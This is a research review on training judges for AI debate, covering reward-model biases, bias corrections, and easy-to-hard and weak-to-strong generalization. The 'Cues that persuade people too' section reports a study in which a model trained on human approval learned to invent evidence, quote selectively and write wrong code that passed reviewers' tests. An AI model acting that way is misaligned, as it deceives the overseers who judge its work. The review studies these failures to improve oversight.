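The reward model did very well on many tests. After training on answers to Python programming problems, for example, it picked the better answer to US history questions 84% of the time. But tests for specific failures showed that it had not learned to judge whether a response followed the instructions. If a prompt offered $100 for disobeying, the model often favored the disobedient response. It also favored accurate answers when the instructions asked for inaccurate ones, and responses that repeated common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues concluded that it was rewarding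 personas that resemble internet text.

A simple rule, picking the response the model had found more predictable as text before any training on preferences, matched the reward model's choice on 70% of test examples. The reward model picked the correct response on only 66%. The researchers suspected that training had drawn on the features most common in internet text, but their evidence for this was weak. Larger models did better on unfamiliar subjects but, on average, no better on the tests for bad habits.

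Methods that use the model's internal representations generalized somewhat better than ordinary fine-tuning. The best, Mass Mean Shift, finds the average difference between the model's internal activity on good and bad responses and uses that direction to score new ones. On the 15 shifts chosen for the final benchmark, the researchers measured each method's gain over the predictability rule as a share of the accuracy the model could reach with training on the test task. Mass Mean Shift gained 12% and fine-tuning 4%, out of a possible 48% or so. Mass Mean Shift was still close to chance or worse on six of the 15 shifts. Fine-tuning was more accurate when training and test data were of the same kind, 94% against 86%, so testing only on familiar data would have favored the method that generalized worse.

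### Length, confidence and flattery in newer models

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured cues by rewriting responses to exaggerate one feature at a time. A language model first added the feature, for example by padding a short answer, and then rewrote that version to remove it. Comparing the two rewrites, instead of a rewrite with the original, kept other effects of rewriting from distorting the result. Four reward models judged the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half of those testing jargon or vagueness. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

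In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. To test whether hedging lowered an answer's score, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of it. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer had the hedge, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

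The flattery test added a user's suggestion to questions that each reward model could answer correctly without it. When the suggestion was wrong, the models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. The highest rate came from an older model, but a recent one reached 58%. Ignorance cannot explain these errors, because the models could already identify the right answers.

Fein and colleagues also found two cues that could affect debates directly. All five reward models favored some answers because of their position in a list. Scores also correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how typical a response was of a particular language model's writing. For individual language models, the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction.

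### Style against correctness

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model will choose a correct answer over a wrong one with a more elaborate style. Its questions cover chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each has a correct answer and a wrong one, and both come in three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold text. Pairing each correct version with each wrong one gives nine pairs per question. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that a model that relied on content would score highly on all three, while one that relied on length or formatting would do well on Easy and badly on Hard.

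In 2024, the reward model with the best average scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard. On the Hard mathematics pairings it was right only 28.4% of the time, far worse than guessing.

The best models have improved a lot since then. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists an overall score of 92.8% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. That score is the average of the three splits, so the model must have scored at least 78.4% on Hard, even if it was perfect on Easy and Normal. Other models remain far behind. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, report that a model with 70 billion parameters scored 96.6% on RewardBench, a more conventional test, but only 52.4% on the Hard split.

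A model can score high on RM-Bench and still be swayed by surface cues, because the benchmark varies only length and Markdown. Fein and colleagues found that the same Skywork model sided with mistaken users 31% of the time. It was also one of the newer models that overcorrected for length and penalized long correct answers.

### Why corrections are only partly successful

Correcting for a cue can reverse a reward model's preference for it. The table shows the accuracy of two older reward models on RM-Bench before and after several corrections. The Skywork figures come from *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), and the FsfairX figures come from Shinoda and colleagues.

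| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork (2024) | None | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Skywork (2024) | Turn off selected formatting features | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
| Skywork (2024) | Subtract the whole effect of formatting | 20.8% | 54.0% | 81.5% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX | Fixed penalty for length | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX | Penalty estimated from length and reward | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

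For the first Skywork correction, Sun and colleagues used 500 pairs of responses that differed only in their Markdown to find ten internal features that consistently responded to formatting, then turned those features off. Across six reward models, this raised Hard accuracy by an average of 7.3 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1. Some loss on Easy is reasonable, since the models had been relying partly on formatting to pick the right answers.

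The second Skywork correction subtracted the average difference in internal activity between formatted and plain text. This greatly improved the model's score on Hard, but the model now did far better when the correct answer was plain than when it was formatted, so it had acquired the opposite bias. Its accuracy on Normal fell to 54.0%, which shows that it had also lost most of its ability to judge content. The estimated length penalty also reversed FsfairX's bias, but it lowered accuracy on Normal only slightly.

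An average over many prompts can hide this kind of reversal. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, reran a published length correction on five reward models. Across all responses, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model compares, four of the models now favored shorter answers. For three of those four, the correlation was stronger than before the correction.

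Removing one cue can also increase the influence of another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model against the newer Skywork reward model, with a penalty for each token in a response. The average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left both confidence and accuracy at their starting levels. A likely reason is that the penalty discouraged hedging, which takes extra words, and reward models already tend to prefer confident answers.

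Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem elsewhere. The outcome depends on what a model writes after training against the corrected reward. None of the 30 published works on corrections they surveyed reported enough to certify success. Twelve reported better outputs from the trained model but had not checked whether other cues had grown stronger.

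Some corrections still improve accuracy substantially. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) estimates which cues most affect a reward model's scores on a new dataset, without knowing which responses are better, and corrects for several at once. Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split from 52.5% to 60.8%. Average accuracy also rose by 6.9 points on a second benchmark and by 18.0 points on a set of real users' choices in which style conflicted with the preferred response. One model's accuracy on that set rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. Language models trained against a corrected reward model were also less wordy and flattering, and an independent AI evaluator rated their quality as comparable.

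Fein and colleagues made reward models' scores depend much less on length by removing a single direction from each model's internal activity. When the corrected models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics question, their average accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same method failed for flattery because stopping the models from agreeing with mistaken users also made them agree less with correct ones or caused other problems.

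### Cues that persuade people too

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that training on human approval can make wrong answers more convincing to people. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the answers and arguments collected by Michael and colleagues. They then trained it against a reward model that had learned from the human verdicts in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. This reward model was close to an imitator, but it judged a single answer and its argument, with no opponent.

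Reviewers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the story in front of them. After the model was trained, the share of its answers they approved rose by 6 percentage points, but its accuracy barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. Training with a second reward model, based on ordinary users' preferences between chatbots, produced a similar rise. As a check, the researchers also trained a model with the correct answers as its reward. That model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

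The trained model had learned to pick quotations selectively, invent evidence and keep its arguments consistent. In one case it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and the reviewer cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. In a separate programming experiment, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, because reviewers in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 such tests per program. The model then produced wrong programs that passed the reviewers' own tests and were harder to read.

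These results are old and the reviewers were rushed, so careful people might have rejected many of the same answers. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to fool people without interacting with them. The reward model had learned some of the reviewers' weaknesses, or at least ones similar enough that the same arguments worked on both.

If a model responds to a surface cue that people ignore, training it on more human verdicts could help. But a model that accurately imitates human verdicts should reproduce the effect of any cue that sways careful people.

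Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favored vague answers much more than people did, but favored lists about as much. The models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people, yet disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the pairs testing flattery. Similar overall rates are therefore weak evidence that a model responds to flattery in the same cases as people.

Their correction shows how the two goals can conflict. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given cue, rewrote the rejected one to include it, and trained the models to keep rejecting it. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Even so, less sensitivity to flattery could be an improvement if the aim is to find the truth.

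The people in that study were mostly online workers doing tasks that took a few minutes, so their choices are closer to quick verdicts than careful ones. Preferring lists is not necessarily an error, because a list can make an answer easier to use.

### What an opponent changes

An opponent in a debate can point out that a surface cue is misleading. In an example from Shinoda and colleagues, a reward model slightly preferred a long, well-formatted explanation of autumn leaves to a short correct one, even though the long answer invented an "autumn hormone" that turns leaves red. A debate opponent could tell the judge that no such hormone exists, but a reward model isn't given that information. In the hidden-passage setup, the judge can also see which quotations are genuine, which would have exposed invented quotations like those in Wen's experiment, but not selective ones.

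Debate gives a judge better reasons to ignore a surface cue, but this helps only if the judge checks the objection, and some of the judges that Elasky and colleagues tested did not.

Some cues should cancel out in a debate. If a judge favors longer speeches but both speeches are equally long, neither side gains. Character limits help keep the lengths similar, and two copies of the same model will usually write in similar styles. But each debater still has a reason to use these cues, because it would lose points if it stopped while its opponent continued. Both could end up filling their speeches with confident phrases that give neither side an advantage and leave less room for the argument.

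Confidence is the cue least likely to cancel out between the two debaters, because honest debaters sometimes have good reason to be unsure. For example, an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument may only be able to give a hedged reply, while the dishonest debater can sound certain about every step. A judge with the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues measured would penalize the honest debater's hedging even though it is accurate.

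### Changing one cue and keeping the argument

The most direct way to look for these problems is to change one cue in one debater's speeches in a finished debate, keep the claims, quotations and order of the argument the same, and measure how far the judge's verdict moves. The test should then be repeated for the other debater, since a cue might help only the side that speaks last or the side that is already ahead. Arnesen and colleagues did something similar when they added a restated question or a fake verdict to a dishonest speech.

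People should judge both versions too, with separate groups for each so that nobody notices the change. Suppose making A sound more confident moves the judge from 60% to 75% for A. If people given ample time stay at 60%, the judge is responding to something careful people ignore. If people given two minutes also move to 75%, the judge has probably learned to predict quick verdicts. If the people given ample time move as well, the judge is imitating its target correctly, but the target is flawed.

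Some cues are easy to change without changing the argument, and others are difficult. Sun and colleagues could make plain versions of responses by deleting Markdown symbols. They also added small polite phrases to the worse responses, which lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%. Length is harder to change this way. In RM-Bench's chat questions, the short correct answers average 40 tokens and the detailed ones 351, so the short versions must leave out a lot of information. Hedging is harder still, because "probably" can be part of the claim. A fair test would have to change the debater's tone without changing how likely the debater says the answer is.

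These tests measure only how the verdict changes, so they don't need an answer key. Researchers can run them on hard debates, where cues are most likely to affect the outcome. A cue that adds 0.64 points, as lists did in the earlier calculation, raises a judge's confidence in the debater who uses it from 95% to 97% in a clear debate. In a close debate, it raises that confidence from 43% to 59%, which reverses the verdict.

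## From easy problems to hard ones when the labels are correct

An imitator's training can go wrong because hard debates differ from easy ones or because some of the human verdicts are mistaken. Studies of easy-to-hard generalization avoid the second problem by training a model on easy problems with correct answers, then testing it on hard problems whose answers are known but were left out of training.

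### How much of the gap easy data closes

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested models on questions about school science, high school and college science and mathematics, and general-knowledge trivia, and on mathematical word problems. They measured hardness in seven ways: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps, and how much trouble smaller models had with the question. By every measure, models were less accurate on harder questions. But the measures correlated only weakly with each other, so a question that was hard by one measure could well be easy by another.

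Each experiment compares the same model's accuracy on hard questions after training on easy ones (E), after training on hard ones (H), and with no training examples at all (U). The supervision gap recovered is

(E − U) / (H − U).

If a model gets 50% of hard questions right untrained, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, easy training has produced 80% of the gain from hard training. For Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, this percentage was usually between 70 and 100. The model needed only about ten examples in its prompt, or 160 for training. A high percentage means only that easy data is nearly as useful as hard data, since the model in the hypothetical example still gets 42% of the hard questions wrong after easy training.

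Transfer weakened as the difference in difficulty grew. On college questions, the share of the gap recovered fell from 74% when the examples came from 8th-grade science to 57% when they came from 3rd-grade science. Debate is meant for questions that nobody can label, such as unsolved scientific ones. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to those questions, since they could test only ones that people had answered reliably.

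Ten school science questions cannot teach a model college physics, so the researchers conclude that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has. The examples do more than show the answer format, because results varied with the difficulty of the examples even when the format stayed the same.

### Evaluators trained on easy mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained models to evaluate solutions as well as write them, so their study is closer to the case of a debate judge. They used competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5 and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy.

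Their evaluators were reward models. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution's final answer is right. A process reward model predicts whether each step is right. People can label the steps for training, or researchers can estimate the labels by checking how often a model reaches the right answer from each step. One way to score a whole solution is to multiply the step scores. Five steps at 0.98 give 0.90, but if one of them drops to 0.10, the product drops to 0.09.

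The process model judged steps better than the outcome model did, but final answers worse. On balanced test sets, where guessing would give 50%, the process model judged 80.4% of steps correctly but only 63.5% of final answers. The outcome model got 64.3% of steps and 71.7% of final answers right. A third model, trained on both kinds of label, did well on both tasks, with 79.8% on steps and 74.4% on final answers. Like the process model, a debate judge that assesses individual claims well could be much worse at picking the winner.

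In one test, a solver wrote many solutions to each problem, an evaluator scored them, and the answer with the highest total score was chosen. One level 5 problem was about a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer and 90 seconds to cross a hallway. The solver confused hours with seconds and answered 36 meters 139 times, and it gave the correct answer of 10 meters 99 times. A simple majority vote would have chosen 36, but the evaluator's scores added up to 23.7 for the correct answer and 11.3 for the wrong one.

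The larger solver and an evaluator trained only on easy problems reached 52.5% on a test set covering all five levels, using up to 1,024 solutions per problem. Majority voting over 256 solutions had reached 43% to 46%. The evaluator's advantage over majority voting was greater on hard problems than on easy ones, so Sun and colleagues concluded that evaluators generalize to hard problems better than solvers do. In programming, an evaluator trained on introductory problems raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 6.0% to 10.7%, and the share of competition problems solved from one in 100 to three in 100.

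The results were less impressive when the evaluator supplied the reward for training a solver. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter solver that had first learned to imitate solutions to easy problems.

| Further training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| Rewarded for correct answers to easy problems | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| Rewarded for correct answers to all problems | 42.0% | 10.7% |
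| Trained on all problems, with correct answers only for easy ones and scores from the process model | 45.4% | 14.9% |

About 260 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the solver trained with the evaluator got only about two more of them right than the one trained on easy answers alone. With a different set of training data, the process model and easy answers raised accuracy on hard problems from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more correct answers. Nearly all the improvement was on easy problems.

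The study does not report a gap recovered because, as the third row shows, a solver trained on correct answers to hard problems did worse on them than one with no further training. The first solver was supposed to set the upper limit and the second the baseline, so there was no gap to recover. The voting results are therefore the better evidence that evaluators can transfer to harder problems, although they measure the accuracy of the chosen answer rather than of the evaluator's own verdicts.

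### Finding mistakes in harder solutions

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested evaluators' verdicts directly on 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. An evaluator had to name the first wrong step in each solution or say there was none. One process model had learned from human labels on MATH, a set of competition problems of medium difficulty. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) breaks down that model's results. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so an evaluator that accepts every solution scores zero.

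| Test problems | First error located | Correct solutions accepted | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 53.1% | 95.3% | 68.2 |
| MATH (competition) | 48.0% | 90.1% | 62.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7% | 87.3% | 50.7 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 29.8% | 86.1% | 44.3 |

On the hardest problems, the evaluator still accepted most correct solutions but located the error in fewer than a third of the faulty ones. A debate judge with this weakness would be dangerous, because a liar can succeed if the judge misses a single false step. The score of another trained evaluator, Skywork-PRM-7B, fell from 70.8 on the easiest set to 21.0 on the hardest. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model that Zheng and colleagues only prompted to find the errors, fell just from 93.2 to 82.4. Part of the decline may therefore occur because small evaluators score each step without reasoning about it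 first.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite pattern in 15 prompted models. On harder problems, the models recognized fewer of the correct solutions, but their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. That ability depended on which model had written the solution, because stronger models made mistakes that were harder to spot.

This may help explain the disagreement. Zheng and colleagues left the weaker solvers out of their two hardest sets, so the errors there came from stronger models. Their evaluators also had to find the exact step with the error, which is harder in a long solution, while Zhou and colleagues' evaluators only had to say whether the solution was correct. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) treats harder questions and unfamiliar solvers as separate causes of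 failure. A debate judge would probably face both, since people will want to use more capable debaters on harder questions.

Some evaluators transfer better than others. In *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025), a small evaluator trained only on MATH outperformed Skywork-PRM-1.5B on both olympiad sets. The paper calls this strong generalization from easier to harder problems, but Skywork-PRM-1.5B scored only about 19 on each set. More labels also help. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that its method improved on ordinary step-by-step training, but a model trained on far more step labels had the best overall score on ProcessBench.

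Canavan and colleagues (2026), who found no method reliable when a cue stood out more than the truth, also ran a severe test of easy-to-hard training. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, using only statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to judge sequences of computer commands. The probe ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model and 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model.

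Cues could easily mislead these methods. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two mathematical solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method, including the number-comparison probe, produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so training on them could not make the probe ignore it, even with perfect labels.

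### Why another study found little transfer

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty with item response theory, which test designers use to compare exam questions. It estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together, from the record of who answered what correctly. In the version they used, a test-taker with ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

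P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with ability and difficulty in place of two responses' scores, so the chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The test-takers were language models from a public leaderboard, with between 4,354 and 5,870 models for each of six datasets.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten groups from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. The model improved mostly on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On much easier or much harder groups, it sometimes did worse than it had without training. They argue that earlier work, including that of Hase and Sun, may have overestimated transfer.

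The studies disagree partly because they measure success differently. Suppose a model gets 80% of hard questions right untrained, and 81% after training on either easy or hard ones. Hase and colleagues would report that training on easy questions achieved the full gain from training on hard ones, while Kordi and colleagues would report a gain of one point. Kordi and colleagues don't give the accuracy of a model trained and tested on separate questions from the same group, so their results can't show how large a gain was possible. On one dataset, school science, training on any group made almost no difference.

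The starting models also differed. The main results from Hase and colleagues used a model with no instruction training, and a few examples could help such a model use what it already knew. Kordi and colleagues started with instruction-trained models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, then adjusted all their parameters over five passes through the data. This further training probably had less knowledge left to draw out and more existing ability to damage. If a model ends up less accurate than it was before the further training, the training has harmed it, which is a different problem from lessons learned on easy problems failing to carry over to hard ones.

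Kordi and colleagues put more weight on how difficulty is measured. Their rankings had little relation to most human measures, so a set of questions that people find hard could contain many that models find easy. This is a serious objection to sorting by school grade, but Hase and colleagues also used a model-based measure and found similar transfer. The finer sorting probably matters more, because it allows larger gaps in difficulty between training and test questions, and both studies found that transfer weakens as the gap grows.

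Neither finding contradicts the voting results in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, since Kordi and colleagues trained only solvers. The findings give good reason to expect a judge to do worse as debates become less like the ones it was trained on, but they don't show how quickly its performance would decline.

### Difficulty for solvers, people and judges

The questions that are hard for models can differ from those that are hard for people. Kordi and colleagues compared their rankings of difficulty for models with human measures of difficulty. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for the length of answers to competition mathematics problems. In another dataset, longer answers tended to go with questions that were easier for models.

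Judging an answer is a different task from producing one. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models generally verified answers more accurately on the tasks they were better at solving. But Sudoku puzzles were easy to verify relative to how hard they were to solve, because checking a finished grid is quick. Matrix multiplication has no such shortcut. Debate can make judging easier still relative to solving, since one side may be able to point out a decisive flaw in an answer that no judge could have assessed alone.

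Good labels run out where careful people stop giving reliable verdicts, so that is the important boundary for a judge trained to imitate human verdicts. A question's school grade level is a poor proxy for this boundary, and so is a solver's success, which Arnesen and colleagues used to sort their test questions.

Zheng and colleagues' labels give a rough measure of how hard solutions are to judge. Their annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics but hesitated so much on the harder problems that the researchers gave them reference solutions. Even then, among the faulty solutions in the final dataset, the first three annotators agreed on 67% at grade school level and 48% in the hardest set. The researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions because no three of the five annotators agreed. This made the benchmark cleaner but removed many of the cases that would show how an evaluator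 behaves when careful people are unsure.

A future study of debate judges could sort debates by this kind of agreement, measured among people with ample time. This sorting would still miss debates in which everyone confidently makes the same mistake.

### Knowing the answer and predicting the verdict

The main experiments here all use labels meant to be correct and score models on whether their answers are correct. If Hase and colleagues are right that easy examples draw out knowledge already in the model, success on hard questions may be weak evidence that the model can predict people's verdicts. For example, if careful people are right on 70% of hard debates, a judge that is right on 95% must disagree with them on at least a quarter of those debates.

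That might be welcome if we could trust the judge's knowledge on questions nobody can check. But a model that succeeds by already knowing the answers loses that advantage when it doesn't know them, as in the hidden-passage setup, or when the question has no answer apart from what people would conclude on reflection. The model may also have seen the test questions before. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule this out for their models.

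A bad argument can also reach the correct answer. Among solutions with the right final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a faulty step in 3.5% of those for grade school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest set. All of these solutions would be marked correct if labeled by outcome, including the ones whose arguments a careful reader would object to. On hard problems, then, training on an answer key gives a judge more reason to reward a debater who argues badly for the right side.

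Results from mathematics may not carry over to debates, even equally difficult ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) found that training models on a procedure written as code or a graph did not reliably help them carry out the same procedure in ordinary language.

Hase and colleagues' explanation leaves room for optimism. If pretraining has already taught a model how careful people respond to arguments, a small number of careful verdicts on easy debates might be enough to make it judge as those people would. To test this, researchers could calculate the same gap between judges trained on easy debates and judges trained on hard ones, but measure agreement with careful verdicts instead of accuracy. They would need careful verdicts on hard debates both to train the judges that set the ceiling and to test both groups,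 and those verdicts are expensive to collect even where people can still reach them.

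## Learning from a weaker teacher's mistaken labels

A model trained on human verdicts learns from the wrong verdicts as well as the right ones, and wrong verdicts are presumably more common on harder debates. Researchers have mostly studied the effect of such mistakes by using a small AI model in place of the person. The small model, or teacher, labels examples, and a larger model, the student, learns from the labels. If the student becomes more accurate than its teacher, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization.

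### A small model teaches a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They used models from the GPT-4 family, now far out of date, which differed in pretraining compute by a factor of up to ten million. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a large model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to measure the ceiling, which is the accuracy the large model reaches when its labels contain no mistakes.

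The performance gap recovered is

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has gained 12 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, so the measure is 0.6. It is 0 if the student is no better than its teacher and 1 if the teacher's mistakes don't lower the student's accuracy. Hase and colleagues used a measure of the same form for easy-to-hard training, but theirs starts from the untrained model's accuracy instead of a teacher's.

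Students nearly always outperformed their teachers, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language classification tasks, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but almost nothing with the smallest teachers.

The third task, reward modeling on pairs of chatbot responses, is the closest to training a debate judge. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. The "correct" labels here were people's choices, so the score measures how well the student predicted those choices, and the teacher's mistakes were wrong predictions of them. Burns and colleagues left open why students did so much worse here than on the language tasks.

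### Letting the student disagree

The researchers then changed the training to make the student trust its own opinion more. Their confidence loss replaces the teacher's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer

The student's own judgement of an answer counts as 1 or 0, however unsure the student is. For the largest students, the weight on that judgement, α, rose to 0.75 early in training. At that weight, if the teacher gives an answer a 40% chance of being right and the student leans towards accepting it, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1, or 85%.

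With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little or did harm on some datasets, and it made smaller students slightly worse. It would also be a strange way to train an imitator, because if the 40% in the example were a person's considered verdict, the loss would train the model to predict 85% instead.

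For reward modeling, Burns and colleagues got better results by first training the student on the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to the gap recovered. They could reach 30% to 40% by also stopping training at the best moment, but they needed the correct labels to identify it. Training on the text first would be easy to copy for debates, since AI debaters can produce any number of unjudged transcripts.

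### Random mistakes and mistakes with a pattern

Two equally accurate teachers can produce very different students. Suppose each labels 1,000 debates and gets 200 wrong. The first teacher's mistakes are random, so about 80% of the labels are right in every kind of debate. The student does best by assigning an 80% probability to the correct side each time. If it then picks the side it considers more likely, it can be right in all 1,000 debates.

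The second teacher is wrong in the 200 debates where the dishonest debater has a genuine but misleading quotation, and right in the rest. A student that can recognize those debates fits the labels best by getting them wrong too. Its accuracy is 80%, the same as its teacher's, so the gap recovered is 0.

Burns and colleagues tested this using science questions and a simple classifier as the student. When the teacher was a classifier that used only some of the student's information, the student could easily reproduce its mistakes and barely improved on it. When the researchers instead introduced the same number of mistakes by flipping correct labels at random, the student became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random flips to the first teacher's labels. The student was roughly as accurate as that teacher had been before the flips, so it removed the random mistakes and kept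 the others. Human verdicts probably contain a similar mixture of random mistakes and mistakes that a student can easily reproduce.

In a more extreme test, the researchers made copying the teacher as easy as possible by ending each question with a sentence that gave the teacher's opinion. Students then recovered an average of 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original tasks. Even with the confidence loss, they recovered less than 5%, compared with about 80%.

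Many human mistakes about debates have a pattern, and a language model may predict them easily because it has learned from so much human writing. The large students in the main experiments had not learned to imitate small models in this way, and larger students copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may therefore overstate how well models would learn from people.

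Theory gives some idea of how far a student could surpass its teacher. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analyze simple two-layer networks and find that, under some conditions, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's. Halving the teacher's error would then cut the student's to a quarter. Under other conditions, the student improves less or not at all.

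Training for too long can undo the improvement. In small image networks, Oh, Song and Yun (2025, *From Linear to Nonlinear*) found that a student with plenty of data corrects its teacher's labels early on but can get worse if training continues. The GPT-4 students showed the same pattern when they were much larger than their teachers, often passing their peak before they had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping when the student did best against the correct answers raised the gap recovered by 15 points, while stopping when it best matched the teacher's labels raised it by only about 5.

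*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training for too long. Its theoretical bounds link the student's calibration to the teacher's, so a judge trained on verdicts from people who are overconfident when they feel nearly certain may become overconfident too.

### Teachers on unfamiliar ground

In the original experiments, the teacher labeled examples of the same kind it had trained on. People judging hard debates would often be in a worse position, because the cases would be unlike those they had learned to judge well.

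In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) used a teacher trained on ordinary photographs to label corrupted ones. The student was less accurate than its teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. They also tested three image datasets in which the camera locations, hospitals or dates were new to the teacher. On average, the teacher was right 45.6% of the time, the student 46.8% and the ceiling model 81.2%.

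Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student first learns from examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher as it continues training. With three teachers, its accuracy on the image datasets averaged 51.5%, compared with 49.7% when all teachers had equal weight. The student usually gave the most weight to the best teacher, even though it never saw the correct answers.

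The method also worked for human preferences. Teachers that had learned which responses people found more helpful labeled which responses were more harmless, and a language model then learned from those labels. RAVEN raised the share of the gap recovered from 22% to 59%, with GPT-4o judging the responses. But the teachers in most of these experiments differed only in their random seeds, and Jeon and colleagues doubt that this captures the variety among human annotators. Starting with unanimous labels is also risky if people share a bias, because the student would learn their shared mistakes early.

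A more varied set of examples does not necessarily help either. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) used photographs with misleading backgrounds. In one dataset, the background matched the kind of bird in 95% of the teacher's training pictures, so the teacher could learn to rely on it. The student outperformed such a teacher when 5% of its own pictures were also mismatched, but its advantage shrank as the researchers raised that proportion towards 50%. They found the same on three other image datasets. Their theory predicts that the drop in the student's advantage tends to grow with the square of the difference between the teacher's and student's proportions of mismatched pictures.

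This seems surprising, since balancing the data usually corrects for a misleading cue. The likely explanation is that the added pictures were the ones the teacher was most prone to mislabel. More mismatches in the student's pictures did help when the teacher had learned from balanced data. For debates, this suggests that collecting more cases in which the confident side is wrong will help only if the people judging them are not misled by confidence.

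### Deciding which labels to use

The simplest way to try to filter out mistaken verdicts is to keep only the labels the teacher is most confident about. Burns and colleagues found that this helped when teachers were right only about 60% of the time, but stopped helping once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Human judges in the 2023 debate study were more accurate than that, so discarding their less confident verdicts might not help much.

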